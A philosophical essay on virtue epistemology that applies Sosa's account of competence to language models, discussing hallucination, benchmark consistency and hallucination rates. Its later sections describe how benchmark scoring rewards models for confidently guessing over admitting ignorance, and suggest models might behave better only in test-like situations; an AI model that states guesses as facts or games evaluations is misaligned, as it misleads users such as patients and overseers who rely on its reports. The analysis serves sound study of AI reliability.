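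Code deliberately keeps her account loose. She thinks philosophers need fiction to understand intellectual virtue and must often settle for accurate generalizations instead of airtight definitions. Her readers disagree about whether she defines knowledge. In *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility*, Brogaard attributes to her the view that knowledge is true belief resulting from epistemically responsible activity, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she offers no definition.

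### Montmarquet on conscientiousness

James Montmarquet came to the subject from ethics, asking when we can blame people who do wrong while believing they are doing right. Axtell mentions Hitler and Mussolini as examples. If we cannot hold such people responsible for their beliefs, it is hard to blame them for acting on them. Montmarquet answers that they escape blame only if the beliefs that seemed to justify their acts came from an exercise of intellectual virtue. If Ellen gives a patient bad advice after an honest search, she may have an excuse that a pharmacist who never looked would not have.

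For Montmarquet, the chief intellectual virtue is conscientiousness, which he understands as a desire to reach truth and avoid error. But he does not think the desire is enough by itself. Someone who badly wants the truth may become so sure of having found it that he stops listening to anyone else, so the desire is compatible with dogmatism and fanaticism. Montmarquet therefore adds other virtues to regulate it:

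- **Impartiality** includes a willingness to learn from other people, freedom from jealousy of their ideas, and a lively sense that one might be wrong.
- **Sobriety** restrains the enthusiast, who loves discovery and novelty so much that he accepts ideas his own evidence does not support.
- **Courage** includes examining alternatives to popular beliefs and persevering against opposition until one is convinced that one is mistaken.

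Impartiality and courage can conflict, and Axtell reports that Montmarquet sees good regulation as a mean between them. Ellen would fall short if she changed her mind whenever a customer disagreed with her, or if she never changed it.

Montmarquet holds that these traits are virtues because a person who desired truth would want to have them. In *Socializing Virtue Epistemology*, Jarczewski and Riggs (2025) call this a radical step because it defines virtue without implying reliable success. On his view, Ellen can be as virtuous as a pharmacist who is always right.

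### The demon and Galileo

Montmarquet defends this with a thought experiment. Suppose we learned that a deceiving demon had arranged our world so that careful and open-minded inquiry led people into error, while haste and prejudice led them to the truth. We would have to conclude that Galileo's intellectual habits had misled him. But Montmarquet thinks we would not immediately decide that Galileo had been intellectually vicious, or start to admire his lazier contemporaries. If so, reliability does not seem to be what makes his traits virtues. Montmarquet also argues that Aristotle, Ptolemy, Galileo, Newton and Einstein seem more or less equally virtuous, though they were not equally successful at reaching the truth.

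Sosa replied to the earlier demon case that the victim's beliefs are justified relative to our environment. This reply does not help with Montmarquet's case, because he asks us to suppose that the demon controls our own world. Galileo's habits would then be unreliable in our environment too.

Reliabilists can also explain why we would still respect Galileo after learning that a demon had made his beliefs false. Sosa could say that those beliefs fit coherently into Galileo's own perspective on how he formed them. Alvin Goldman similarly calls a belief "weakly" justified if the believer is blameless, even when the process behind it is unreliable. A reliabilist can therefore say that we would respect Galileo for proceeding sensibly given what he had to go on.

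This is a reasonable reply, but coherence and blamelessness may not be quite what we admire in Galileo. Axtell points out that a person might meet Sosa's standard of coherence and still be irresponsible, for example by never looking for evidence against her views. And we admire Galileo, whereas we might only excuse someone who had never had a chance to learn better.

Even so, the thought experiment supports a weaker conclusion than Montmarquet's. It concerns our opinion of someone we already admire, but we should also consider what we would teach our children once we knew about the demon. If careful inquiry led to error, a person who wanted the truth would want to stop being careful, so by Montmarquet's own test carefulness would no longer be a virtue for anyone who knew this. Galileo keeps our admiration because he had every reason to expect care to work. This suggests that an intellectual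 virtue needs some connection to truth, even if only that a sensible person would expect the trait to lead to it.

A reliabilist can more easily answer the comparison of great scientists. Ptolemy had no telescope, and Sosa's definition already makes competence relative to conditions. Newton and Einstein may have been equally competent but had different resources.

### Zagzebski's two components

In *Virtues of the Mind* (1996), Linda Zagzebski defines a virtue as a lasting, acquired excellence that includes both a motivation to bring about some end and reliable success in doing so. By a motive she means an emotion that starts and directs action. As Baehr explains in *Character in Epistemology* (2006), she holds that all intellectual virtues share an ultimate end, "cognitive contact with reality", which covers truth, knowledge and understanding. Each virtue also has its own immediate end,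 which the virtuous person pursues because they want the truth. For example, an open-minded person tries to consider other people's views on their merits, and an intellectually courageous person tries to hold on to well-supported beliefs under pressure.

On this account neither pharmacist is virtuous, because Nora lacks the motive and Ellen lacks the success. In *Responses*, Zagzebski (2000) compares people like Ellen to a man who means to be kind but is so inept that he constantly hurts people's feelings. She would not call him kind, because she thinks morality is concerned both with the condition of a person's heart and with making the world a better place. She admits that reasonable people disagree about this. William Alston, for example, denies that calling something a virtue implies that it succeeds.

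Zagzebski also says, unlike Montmarquet, that we would not consider carefulness or open-mindedness a virtue unless we thought it led to truth. But as Jarczewski and Riggs explain, she ultimately derives a virtue's value from the goodness of its motive rather than from its success. This fits her complaint that an espresso machine's reliability adds nothing to the espresso.

Zagzebski then defines knowledge as belief that arises out of acts of intellectual virtue. In Baehr's summary, such an act has four parts. A pharmacist who answers a question through an act of thoroughness

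1. has the motive characteristic of thoroughness,
2. does what a thorough person would characteristically do in the circumstances,
3. achieves the immediate end of thoroughness, by examining the evidence properly, and
4. reaches the truth because of these features of what she did.

Zagzebski includes the word "because" to exclude lucky successes, such as when the man reads the right time from a faulty watch. She does not require the pharmacist to have the virtue already, so a child, or an adult who is usually careless, can gain knowledge by acting well once.

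Baehr doubts that the four conditions are enough. He imagines an open-minded and humble scholar trying to find out who wrote an obscure work of fourteenth-century mysticism. Most of the evidence points to a particular man, but when the scholar consults his colleagues, they tell him confidently that the author was a woman. He does not realize that they have been influenced by a thinker who holds that men are incapable of genuine mystical experience. Out of sincere respect for their views and a sense of his own fallibility, he comes to agree with them. The author was in fact a woman. The scholar seems to satisfy Zagzebski's definition, but he was right only because his colleagues' prejudice happened to lead them to the correct answer.

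Baehr suggests that Zagzebski could respond by requiring the full range of virtues relevant to the situation, including sensitivity to evidence and some tenacity. This would bring her closer to Montmarquet, who also thought that one good intellectual quality could lead a person astray unless others balanced it.

Surprisingly, Zagzebski's definition seems to imply that if Nora's only motive is fear, she does not know that two drugs are dangerous together, even after she has looked them up and found the right answer. Greco objects that a person with a reliable cognitive character can have knowledge without a virtuous motive. Zagzebski answers that "mere machine-like reliability" in reaching the truth is not enough for knowledge. She denies that a savant who produces correct answers, but can say nothing about how he reaches them, knows that they are correct. She is less sure about a mathematical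 genius, who may have unusual virtues rather than none, and would want to hear the genius describe how she gets her results.

But Zagzebski also says she is offering a theory of human knowledge, not an analysis of the concept, and that other intelligent species might have different virtues from ours. Her remark about machine-like reliability therefore may not apply to every possible machine.

### When the lights go out

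Some knowledge seems to require no virtue of character. Suppose a woman is working in her study at night when the power fails and the lights go out. She knows at once that the room has gone dark. She did not inquire into anything, and a careless or closed-minded person would have known it just as quickly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that exercising virtuous character cannot be necessary for knowledge. Greco makes a similar point about a pedestrian who sees a large truck coming toward her. She surely knows it is there, whether or not she is motivated to be careful or open-minded.

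Replying to a related objection from Alston, Zagzebski says that perception is probably never purely passive. We can pay attention, notice things and reflect on what we have just seen, and reasonable people do this as much as they have learned is necessary. Even when they do not, they would if circumstances required it. She calls such cases low-grade knowledge. Brogaard adds that, on Zagzebski's view, intellectually virtuous people presume their senses are right unless they have good reason to doubt them. So people who simply believe their eyes are doing what a virtuous person would do, as are young children and animals.

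Some cases might involve no conscious or voluntary activity, and would involve none even if circumstances were different. Zagzebski does not know whether these would be low-grade knowledge or fall short of knowledge. She does not think the question matters much, and suggests that she and Alston may have different examples of knowledge in mind. He may think first of perception, while she is more interested in beliefs about science, history or philosophy.

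This response explains how the woman in the study could have behaved as a virtuous person would, but it does not identify the motive that Zagzebski's definition requires. Even *Motivated Cognition in Perception, Memory and Testimony* (2004), a dissertation defending responsibilism, calls it counterintuitive to require a motive for low-grade knowledge. Brogaard replies to Greco that the pedestrian does want to know whether anything is coming, because otherwise she would have no reason to look. Brogaard holds that when we have no such desire, as when a driver takes his usual exit without thinking, we do not know what we are doing.

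The reply works better for the truck than for the lights. A woman absorbed in her work has no wish to find out whether the lights are still on, but she cannot help knowing when they go out. If we credit her with a standing interest in her surroundings, then almost everyone who is awake has the required motive, and it no longer distinguishes conscientious people from careless ones.

Another response is to give an account of good inquiry instead of trying to define knowledge. Baehr argues that intellectual character has no central role in the analysis of knowledge, and looks for a role elsewhere. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a project of this kind needs a unified set of substantial questions that belong to epistemology rather than ethics. The article argues that Code identifies no such set, and that Montmarquet's questions are really about moral responsibility. It treats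 Jonathan Kvanvig's project as more promising. He asks how people become better thinkers over the course of a life, partly by imitating good examples, and what makes physics better off than astrology.

For someone with a difficult question, the retreat is smaller than it might seem. Investigating a rare combination of drugs is more like doing research than like noticing that the lights have gone out, so an account of good inquiry still covers much of what a patient would want from a pharmacist. Responsibilists do, however, lose the claim that Nora, who checks everything but cares only about lawsuits, does not know what she is talking about.

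### Virtuous acts without virtuous traits

Zagzebski allows a person to gain knowledge through an admirable act before she has acquired the virtue. On the traditional view, which goes back to Aristotle, such an act is only what a virtuous person would have done, because virtuous acts have to come from virtuous traits. Mueller (2025), in *Rethinking Epistemic Responsibilist Virtue*, instead explains virtuous traits in terms of virtuous acts and calls this view Act First Responsibilism.

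In one of Mueller's examples, you and a friend hear a speaker argue for cutting social welfare programs. Your friend disagrees but listens carefully and asks the speaker to elaborate in order to understand the reasoning. We would call this open-minded without knowing whether your friend usually behaves this way. If your friend had listened only out of fear of interrupting, the act might still have been right, but it would not have been virtuous.

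According to Mueller, a person performs an act of a given intellectual virtue if and only if her primary motive is truth and she acts from that motive in accordance with the end of the virtue. She possesses the trait if and only if she performs such acts in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations. The definition includes possible situations because a virtuous person would also act well in situations that have not yet come up. It also makes virtue a matter of degree and allows for narrow traits, such as being conscientious about the work of Camus but careless about Foucault. This fits the evidence that people's conduct varies with the situation.

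According to Mueller, a virtuous trait involves two dispositions, one to be motivated by truth and one to act as the virtue requires. A person can have both without having the virtue. Suppose a pharmacist often wishes she understood drugs better and is good at looking things up, but does so only when her manager is watching. Her wish to understand has no effect on whether she checks. To become conscientious, she would have to strengthen the connection between the two dispositions until her wish regularly led her to check. Mueller compares this to how connections between nodes strengthen in neural network models of the mind.

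One might object that a single good act is too slight to be called virtue. Mueller replies that we admire and imitate single acts, such as the American football player Colin Kaepernick's 2016 decision to kneel in protest at racial injustice. The example is a little awkward, because Kaepernick was trying to draw attention to an injustice, not to find out the truth about something, but the general point seems right. Mueller also borrows the coffee analogy that Zagzebski used against reliabilists, arguing that a well-motivated act is no better for having come from a settled trait. If the analogy works against reliabilists, it seems to work equally well against anyone who thinks a virtuous character adds value to the acts it produces.

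However, we can predict little about someone's next act from a single one. Mueller accepts that people who act virtuously more often are better epistemic agents, and that we rely on traits to predict what someone will do. A patient who expects to come back next month is therefore better served by a conscientious pharmacist than by one conscientious answer. The advantage of Mueller's view is that we can ask whether an answer was conscientious without first settling the speaker's character, though we would still have to find out what motivated the answer.

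### Do reliabilists need a truth motive?

Brogaard argues that the two camps are closer than they appear, because Greco and Sosa are themselves committed to a truth motive.

Greco nearly says this. In *Achieving Knowledge* (2010), he requires a knower to be responsible as well as reliable. Her belief is responsible if it results from intellectual dispositions that she manifests when she is motivated to believe the truth. He applies this condition to two of BonJour's other clairvoyants, who resemble Norman except that they have evidence against their beliefs. Samantha believes, through a perfectly reliable power, that the President is in New York, despite a mass of news reports, faked by officials, that place him in Washington. Maud trusts her power even though friends and relatives have shown her strong scientific evidence that no such power is possible. Greco says that neither knows where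 the President is, because it is irresponsible to ignore evidence that one has no reason to think misleading.

Montmarquet asks how a notion as basic as responsibility could have such a limited role. Brogaard answers that the responsibility condition applies to all knowledge, and that Greco only happened to discuss it in connection with clairvoyants.

Sosa is harder to cite in support of the view that intellectual virtue requires a motive such as love of truth. He holds that to know something "full well" a person must also judge competently whether she is in a position to answer, and that this takes conscientiousness. But he defines conscientiousness as a competence to avoid negligence and recklessness, and says that the virtues that constitute knowledge require "not love but competence". People can pursue knowledge purely for its technological benefits. *Must We Love Epistemic Goods?* (2021)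 similarly challenges the widely held view that intellectual virtues require a love of things like truth, and questions whether we need that love to explain the scope, quality or value of virtue.

Brogaard gives two reasons for thinking that Sosa needs a truth motive anyway. The first concerns Sosa's claim that when a person knows something full well, her success is attributable to her as her own doing. Following the philosopher Gary Watson, Brogaard holds that this requires her to have adopted the end she achieves as her own. Someone who does not care whether a claim is true has not adopted the end of believing the truth about it.

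The other reason is that character virtues make no sense without motives. A person who tells the truth only because she fears being caught in a lie is not honest. Brogaard applies this to Harry, a pilot who is supposed to look at the fuel tank before takeoff. Harry is in a hurry, so he asks his co-pilot, who correctly tells him that the tank is full. Harry has knowledge of the lowest grade, but he does not know full well that the tank is full, because he did not care enough about the risk of being wrong. Brogaard argues that to care about that risk is to care about the truth.

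The comparison with honesty proves too much, because if fear of being caught disqualifies the truth-teller, fear of a lawsuit should disqualify Nora. But Brogaard agrees with Sosa that one can be motivated to believe the truth without caring about it for its own sake. Nora has this kind of motivation, since she wants the right answer only because the wrong one could ruin her. So even if the argument succeeds, it commits Sosa only to requiring a motive that Nora already has, which is less than responsibilists usually require.

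It may not establish even that much. Harry's mistake was failing to look. If another pilot had been trained to look every time, whatever he cared about, Sosa could credit him with a competence to avoid negligence. Sosa also already says that a success is attributable to a person only if it is due to her aim as well as her competence. He can hold that aiming at the truth is enough to make it her end, even if she has no particular feeling about it.

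Greco's condition gives Brogaard better support. It requires a belief to come from dispositions that the person manifests when she is motivated to believe the truth, but she need not be so motivated when she forms the belief. The woman in the dark study therefore meets the condition, because she learns that the lights are out by using the same eyesight she uses when she is trying to find something out. Samantha presumably fails it, because a person who really wanted to know where the President was would pay attention to the news. Brogaard is right that Greco's account includes a truth motive, but Greco uses it to identify which of a person's ways of forming beliefs are responsible, and it need not prompt each belief.

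Brogaard proposes a more demanding version, which requires the person to use a disposition because she believes, at least implicitly, that it is a reliable way to acquire a true belief. That would make the resulting belief more clearly her own achievement. It might also exclude infants, who trust their eyes but probably have no view about whether their eyes are reliable.

Greco words his account as though a knower wants the truth at least some of the time, which is a safe assumption about people. Something that never wanted the truth would have no dispositions that it manifested when it wanted the truth, so on a literal reading none of its beliefs could be knowledge, however reliable they were. We could instead ask which dispositions it would manifest if it wanted the truth, but it is hard to see what would determine the answer for something that had never wanted anything.

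## Does a language model have a competence for telling the truth?

Sosa's definition of a competence does not mention what the knower wants, so it avoids the problem Greco's account has with things that have never wanted anything. It requires only that a thing with a certain inner nature would mostly be right about a certain field, in suitable conditions and a suitable environment. We can apply the definition to a language model without first deciding what, if anything, motivates it. However, Sosa wrote it for things that have beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model believes anything.

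### From beliefs to statements

The patient with the two drugs does not need to settle that disagreement, because her safety depended on whether the sentence she read on the screen was true. Ohlhorst, in *Virtues for AI*, a paper on the kinds of virtue that artificial systems could have, also speaks of true statements where Sosa speaks of true beliefs. We can restate the definition in the same way. A speaker has a competence for telling the truth about a field if, because of its inner nature, its answers to questions in that field would mostly be true and seldom false when the conditions and environment are suitable.

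The change matters because people can rarely choose what to believe, but they can usually choose whether to speak. A pharmacist may be unable to help having a hunch about a rare drug, but she can keep it to herself. A speaker therefore has two success rates, the share of questions it answers truly and the share of its answers that are true, and these can differ greatly.

People also make statements for purposes other than informing. If a user asks for a murder mystery and the model has two harmless drugs kill the victim, it has not shown incompetence. So the suitable conditions must include a user who wants a factual answer.

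A telephone line that plays recorded answers to a dozen common questions about aspirin could pass the restated test, although nobody would say that the line knows anything about aspirin. If a language model passes, this shows only that it has one of the things that reliabilists think knowledge requires.

### Filling in the definition

A language model's inner nature consists mainly of its parameters, but it also includes the way the model takes in text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered "2" or "3" every time. Models receive text in chunks, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, so DeepSeek-V3 had no separate letters to count. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and found the one D. Similarly, people have to count the faces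 of Sosa's dodecahedron.

The environment is the world as the model's training texts describe it. If a manufacturer changes what is in a pill after training ends, the model may give a wrong answer without becoming less competent, like the pharmacist whose labels someone has switched. A model that searches the web depends on a different environment, which includes whatever other people have posted there.

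Suitable conditions include a clear question. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. The patient's question is unclear in a similar way if she leaves out the dose. Conditions also include whether the model can search and how long it reasons before it answers. The patient may not know these settings, whereas a person judging a color can see whether the light is good.

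The field of a model's competence is harder to define, because its reliability varies within a subject. A model is far more likely to get Einstein's birthday right than the birthday of someone who appears in a single obituary. Kalai and colleagues explain why by treating the model as a classifier that accepts a sentence as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that a well-calibrated pretrained model's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's, minus a correction that is small when the possible errors far outnumber the valid answers. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right one and no pattern to learn, so the classifier has little information for telling them apart. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

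A language model probably has a better chance of being competent about drug interactions than about birthdays. Drugs that act on the body in similar ways tend to have similar dangers, so a model could be right about a pair it had never read about. But some interactions are nearly isolated facts, and patients most need help with those.

Kalai and colleagues' result applies to pretrained models and does not show that every system must make things up. They describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise says that it does not know. It would never be wrong, but it could answer such a narrow range of questions that its ability might not be broad enough to count as a competence in Sosa's sense.

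### One answer, many success rates

Even with the variables filled in, we have to decide which success rate matters. Suppose the model tells the patient not to combine her drugs. Perhaps it is right 80 percent of the time in general, 88 percent on medical questions, 97 percent on questions about two common drugs, and 91 percent when it answers without a search. This answer belongs to all four categories, and also to the model's answers to people who sound worried. All four figures can be accurate, and each gives the success rate of a process that produced this answer.

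This is the generality problem, which came up earlier with the pharmacist and her cancer drugs. If an answer counts as competent when a reliable type of process produced it, we need to know which type. A very broad type groups the patient's question with questions about medieval law. A type so narrow that it contains only this answer has a success rate of 100 percent if the answer is true, so every true answer would come from a perfectly reliable process.

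Very narrow types are slightly less absurd for language models than for people, because a model can be asked the same question repeatedly in fresh conversations, while a pharmacist can be asked it for the first time only once. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. So "this model answering this exact question" is a type with its own success rate. It still cannot be the only type that matters, since a model might repeat one lucky guess every time.

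The choice of type also affects which model looks most competent. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 factual questions in six domains, including health, law and software engineering. Models from three companies led in different domains. They advise people to choose a model for its intended use, which is sensible, but it means nobody can say which model is most reliable without specifying the subject.

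One response is to let the type depend on what the person asking knows. The patient can tell before reading the answer that her question is about two common drugs, so she should use the model's success rate on such questions, if anyone has measured it. A pharmacologist who knew that the model was weak on blood thinners would use a narrower type. This seems right for deciding whether to rely on the model. It is less satisfying for deciding whether the answer manifested a competence, because that should not depend on what the reader knows. Conee and Feldman's doubt about finding a principled way to choose the type therefore applies to models as much as to people.

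### What is the model aiming at?

Ohlhorst classifies virtues by domain, norm and mode. The domain is the area in which the trait is excellent, which may be moral, epistemic, aesthetic or practical. The norm is what makes the trait excellent. On some views this is a fact about the agent, such as being like someone we admire or having capacities that work well. On others it is a value, such as truth, the agent's flourishing or the harmony of a community. The mode is how the trait relates to the norm, and here Ohlhorst uses the familiar division between reliabilist and responsibilist virtues.

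A competence for telling the truth is epistemic in domain and reliabilist in mode, and its norm is truth. This classification is useful because it shows that we could evaluate the same model differently, for example by asking how closely it resembles an exemplary researcher. A model might do well on that test, with careful prose and plenty of references, and still be wrong about the drugs. Ohlhorst surveyed the literature and found that almost all of it concerned moral virtues for machines. The only properly epistemic proposal was for a virtue of inventiveness.

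Ohlhorst thinks that Sosa's account is the most promising for AI. Aristotelian virtue requires an agent who weighs reasons, and many philosophers doubt that AI systems are such agents. A competence in Sosa's sense is only a disposition to succeed when one tries. Reliability is also fairly easy to measure. Sosa's account also includes auxiliary competences, which put a knower in a position to use her other abilities, and these can include something like good intellectual habits. Ohlhorst's example is a plugin that made ChatGPT check its replies against Wikipedia before giving them. The plugin had no sense of responsibility, but it gave the system a habit that made its answers more reliable.

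Ohlhorst denied that language models have an epistemic competence, because they aim to reproduce patterns in their training text, which is a linguistic goal rather than an epistemic one. If they often say true things, this is because true things are often plausible and the training text is fairly accurate. On this view, they have at best a practical virtue in producing language, which is more like a knife's sharpness than a person's virtue. The objection matters for Sosa's account because an archer who aims at one target and hits another does not deserve credit for hitting the second.

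Some of the mathematics of hallucination fits this picture. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala has no notion of truth apart from the documents. A statement is a fact if it belongs to the range of documents from which the training text comes, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that Wikipedia does not contain. A model that repeated Wikipedia's mistakes would not be hallucinating by this definition. But the definition serves to make certain proofs possible, and it does not establish what a finished chat assistant aims at.

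There are better reasons to doubt the objection. The fact that models produce one word after another isn't enough to support it, because human speakers do that too, as Kalai and colleagues point out. It also isn't enough that a model's reliability depends on accurate texts, since a pharmacist's depends on accurate textbooks. Training also continues after pretraining. Where this later training rewards answers for being true and not for their tone, the model's dispositions survive partly because they lead to true answers, so truth is arguably what they are for. A model might therefore aim at truth in arithmetic and at plausibility in nutrition, in the thin sense in which Sosa allows a heartbeat to have an aim.

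Questions whose plausible answer is false can distinguish aiming at truth from aiming at plausibility. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training after the first phase makes models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which are plausible enough to have fooled many people. This suggests that truth has at least some influence on the finished model's answers.

Ohlhorst's harsher judgments date from the period of early ChatGPT, Bing and Bard. Those chatbots were not sensitive to their own mistakes, and Ohlhorst wrote that machine learning models could not reason, plan or investigate, and solved problems only by luck or because the training data contained the solution. Models now reason at length, run code, search and check sources. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent advances a computer-checked proof of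 the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. No training text contained that proof, and its 17 million lines are hard to attribute to luck.

The proof is also a problem for a milder view. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, grants that language models have roughly the kind of justification that reliabilists describe, but argues that they only pass on information whose basis other people have already worked out. This fairly describes a model that repeats a drug leaflet from memory, but not one that proves something new. Hila also holds that reflective knowledge requires understanding why a claim counts as true or, failing that, consistently evaluating the reliability of one's sources. A model that finds two conflicting leaflets and prefers the regulator's is at least behaving like someone who evaluates sources. Hila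 could still deny that the model understands what it is doing, but a competence for telling the truth does not require that understanding.

### Fast and slow thinking

The change from early chatbots to models that reason bears on another of Ohlhorst's proposals, about how the two kinds of virtue are related. Psychologists often distinguish Type 1 thinking, which is fast and automatic, like recognizing a face, from Type 2 thinking, which is slow and controlled, like working out a tax return. Ohlhorst holds that reliabilist virtues are the excellences of Type 1 thinking and responsibilist virtues are the excellences of Type 2, which would mean that the two camps have been describing different parts of the same mind.

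The short abstract *Dual Virtues for AI Systems?* argues that a competent AI would need both fast and slow kinds of virtue. With only the fast kind, it would be limited to contexts where it happened to be reliable and would passively accept whatever came to it. An AI with only the slow kind would be hopelessly inefficient, because it would have to sort through raw data before it could think about anything. The abstract adds that AI models lacked this dual structure, because the statistical models that resembled Type 1 thinking and the rule-based programs that resembled Type 2 were separate systems.

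DeepSeek-R1's success in counting Ds looks like the missing combination of fast and slow thinking, since a slow, explicit procedure corrects a fast, wrong guess. The resemblance may be superficial, because the same network produces both the quick answer and each step of the slow one. But on this proposal, slow thinking is valuable because it solves problems, investigates and monitors other thinking, and a model can do these things more or less well whatever it is made of.

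Responsibilists would probably object that the proposal leaves out motive, which they care about most. Slow thinking makes conscientious inquiry possible, but for Montmarquet or Zagzebski it becomes a virtue only when a person does it out of a desire for truth. A forger can also think slowly and with great control about how to deceive a museum. The proposal does explain how a model could have the habits of a careful inquirer, such as double-checking, before we know whether it has the motive.

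Those habits do not always help. *VIALS-AA* (2026), from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, describes a test in which models answered questions about scientific images and could run code and inspect the images as often as they liked. The company ran each of the 161 tasks three times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often per task as GPT-6.1 Sol, but their scores were almost the same, at 60 and 59 percent. Models often got a question wrong after inspecting the image extensively. Similarly, a persistent pharmacist who keeps rereading a smudged label might do better to ask for a clean copy.

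### Right once and right every time

Sosa defines competence by whether a speaker *would* be right, and a single correct answer is weak evidence of that. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, designed a test to address this problem. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. An original question was included only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Because the questions were chosen to expose weak spots, the results do not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general.

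The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Given repeated tries, each got at least one right answer in every group of question variants. But when Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the five averaged 85.8 percent.

Part of that drop is arithmetic. A speaker who is right 97 percent of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will get four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). So the consistent score gives a better idea of what a person who asks many questions can expect, but it does not reveal a further defect that the single-try score missed. The models could do every kind of task some of the time, so their failures on these tasks are mostly not failures of capacity.

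Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text and symbols. Competence therefore depends heavily on the field. A patient who types the names of her drugs relies on something models do well, but if she sends a photograph of two boxes, she also relies on their visual perception. The definition of competence allows for this, since someone can have excellent judgment about drugs and poor eyesight. But Sosa's requirement that a competent person not be grossly defective is a comparison with other people, and it is unclear what to compare a model with when it can help prove a theorem about prime numbers but miscount the mugs.

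Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model, at 92.4 percent. It may well be the most dependable speaker available on these tasks, but it seems less dependable when it does not know the answer.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer, a blank, or "I don't know" earns nothing, a student should never leave a blank, because even a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average. They prove that this holds whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer.

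Most tests of language models give no credit for saying "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave none and the tenth gave only partial credit. A model that guesses when it is unsure will therefore score higher on nearly every test than an otherwise identical model that always admits it is unsure. This gives developers who want high scores a reason to prefer the model that guesses, even if they would rather talk to the other one. Searching the web does not remove this incentive, because a guess still scores higher than an admission of ignorance when the search finds nothing.

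The remedy they propose is to charge for errors. Choose a level of confidence, *t*, below which the model should not answer. Give one point for a correct answer, nothing for "I don't know", and take away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can then expect to earn

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points by answering. This is more than zero when *p*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*t*. Multiplying out gives *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*, which is the same as *p* > *t*. So answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the chosen level.

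An error loses one point if *t* is 0.5, three points if it is 0.75, and nine if it is 0.9. In ordinary exams, *t* is zero. The right level depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In a pub quiz almost any guess is worth making, but a patient who wrongly hears that two drugs are safe together is much worse off than one who hears "I'm not sure."

Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state how confident a model should be before it answers. Otherwise, a cautious model may do better under one hidden penalty and a bold model under another, so it isn't clear which is the better test-taker. If the required confidence is stated, one model could be best at every level by answering exactly when its confidence is high enough. To do this, a model needs a usable estimate of how likely it is to be right. There is some evidence that models have one and that training can damage it. On multiple-choice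 questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

### How often models guess

Jackson and colleagues designed AA-Omniscience to measure guessing separately from knowledge. The questions require short, exact answers that only an expert is likely to know. The models cannot use search or other tools. The instructions tell them that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

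The "hallucination rate" is the proportion of questions a model failed to answer correctly for which it gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or an admission that it didn't know. This is different from the share of a model's answers that are false. In the original 2025 test, GPT-5 answered 39 percent of the questions correctly, which tied for the best result, but its hallucination rate was 81 percent. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16 percent correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26 percent, so it was better at holding back a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one.

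Jackson and colleagues also combined the two in a single score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. An error lowers this score as much as a correct answer raises it, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' terms. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused to answer any question, which would score zero, would have come fourth.

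The current version has 3,000 private questions and, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, still allows no tools. Leading models now differ widely. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports hallucination rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra.

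The model that was most consistent on easy questions, and second best at answering hard ones correctly, guessed more often than not when it did not have the answer. These results are compatible because they concern different fields and conditions, but they make it hard to call a model simply reliable or unreliable.

A low hallucination rate is not always better, since a model can achieve one by answering very few questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 percent of the questions correctly and Argon 48 percent. Out of every 100 questions, Carbon got about ten more right than Argon and only two or three more wrong. If an error loses one point, Carbon is clearly ahead. Argon draws level only when an error loses about four points, which corresponds to a *t* of roughly 0.8. A patient asking about dangerous drugs might well set *t* higher than that, and Argon would then suit her better even though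 it answers fewer questions correctly.

Test designers have begun to respond to Kalai and colleagues' complaint. Artificial Analysis (2026) compiles a widely used index for comparing models' general ability. Since October, a model's hallucination rate has determined 5 percent of its score, compared with 10 percent for accuracy on the same questions. Some newer tests explicitly let models decline to answer. Artificial Analysis also checks whether a model makes the same decision when someone rewords the options or negates the question. If developers train for these scores as they did for the old ones, models should guess less, though perhaps only in situations that look like tests.

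### Is knowing when to abstain part of the competence?

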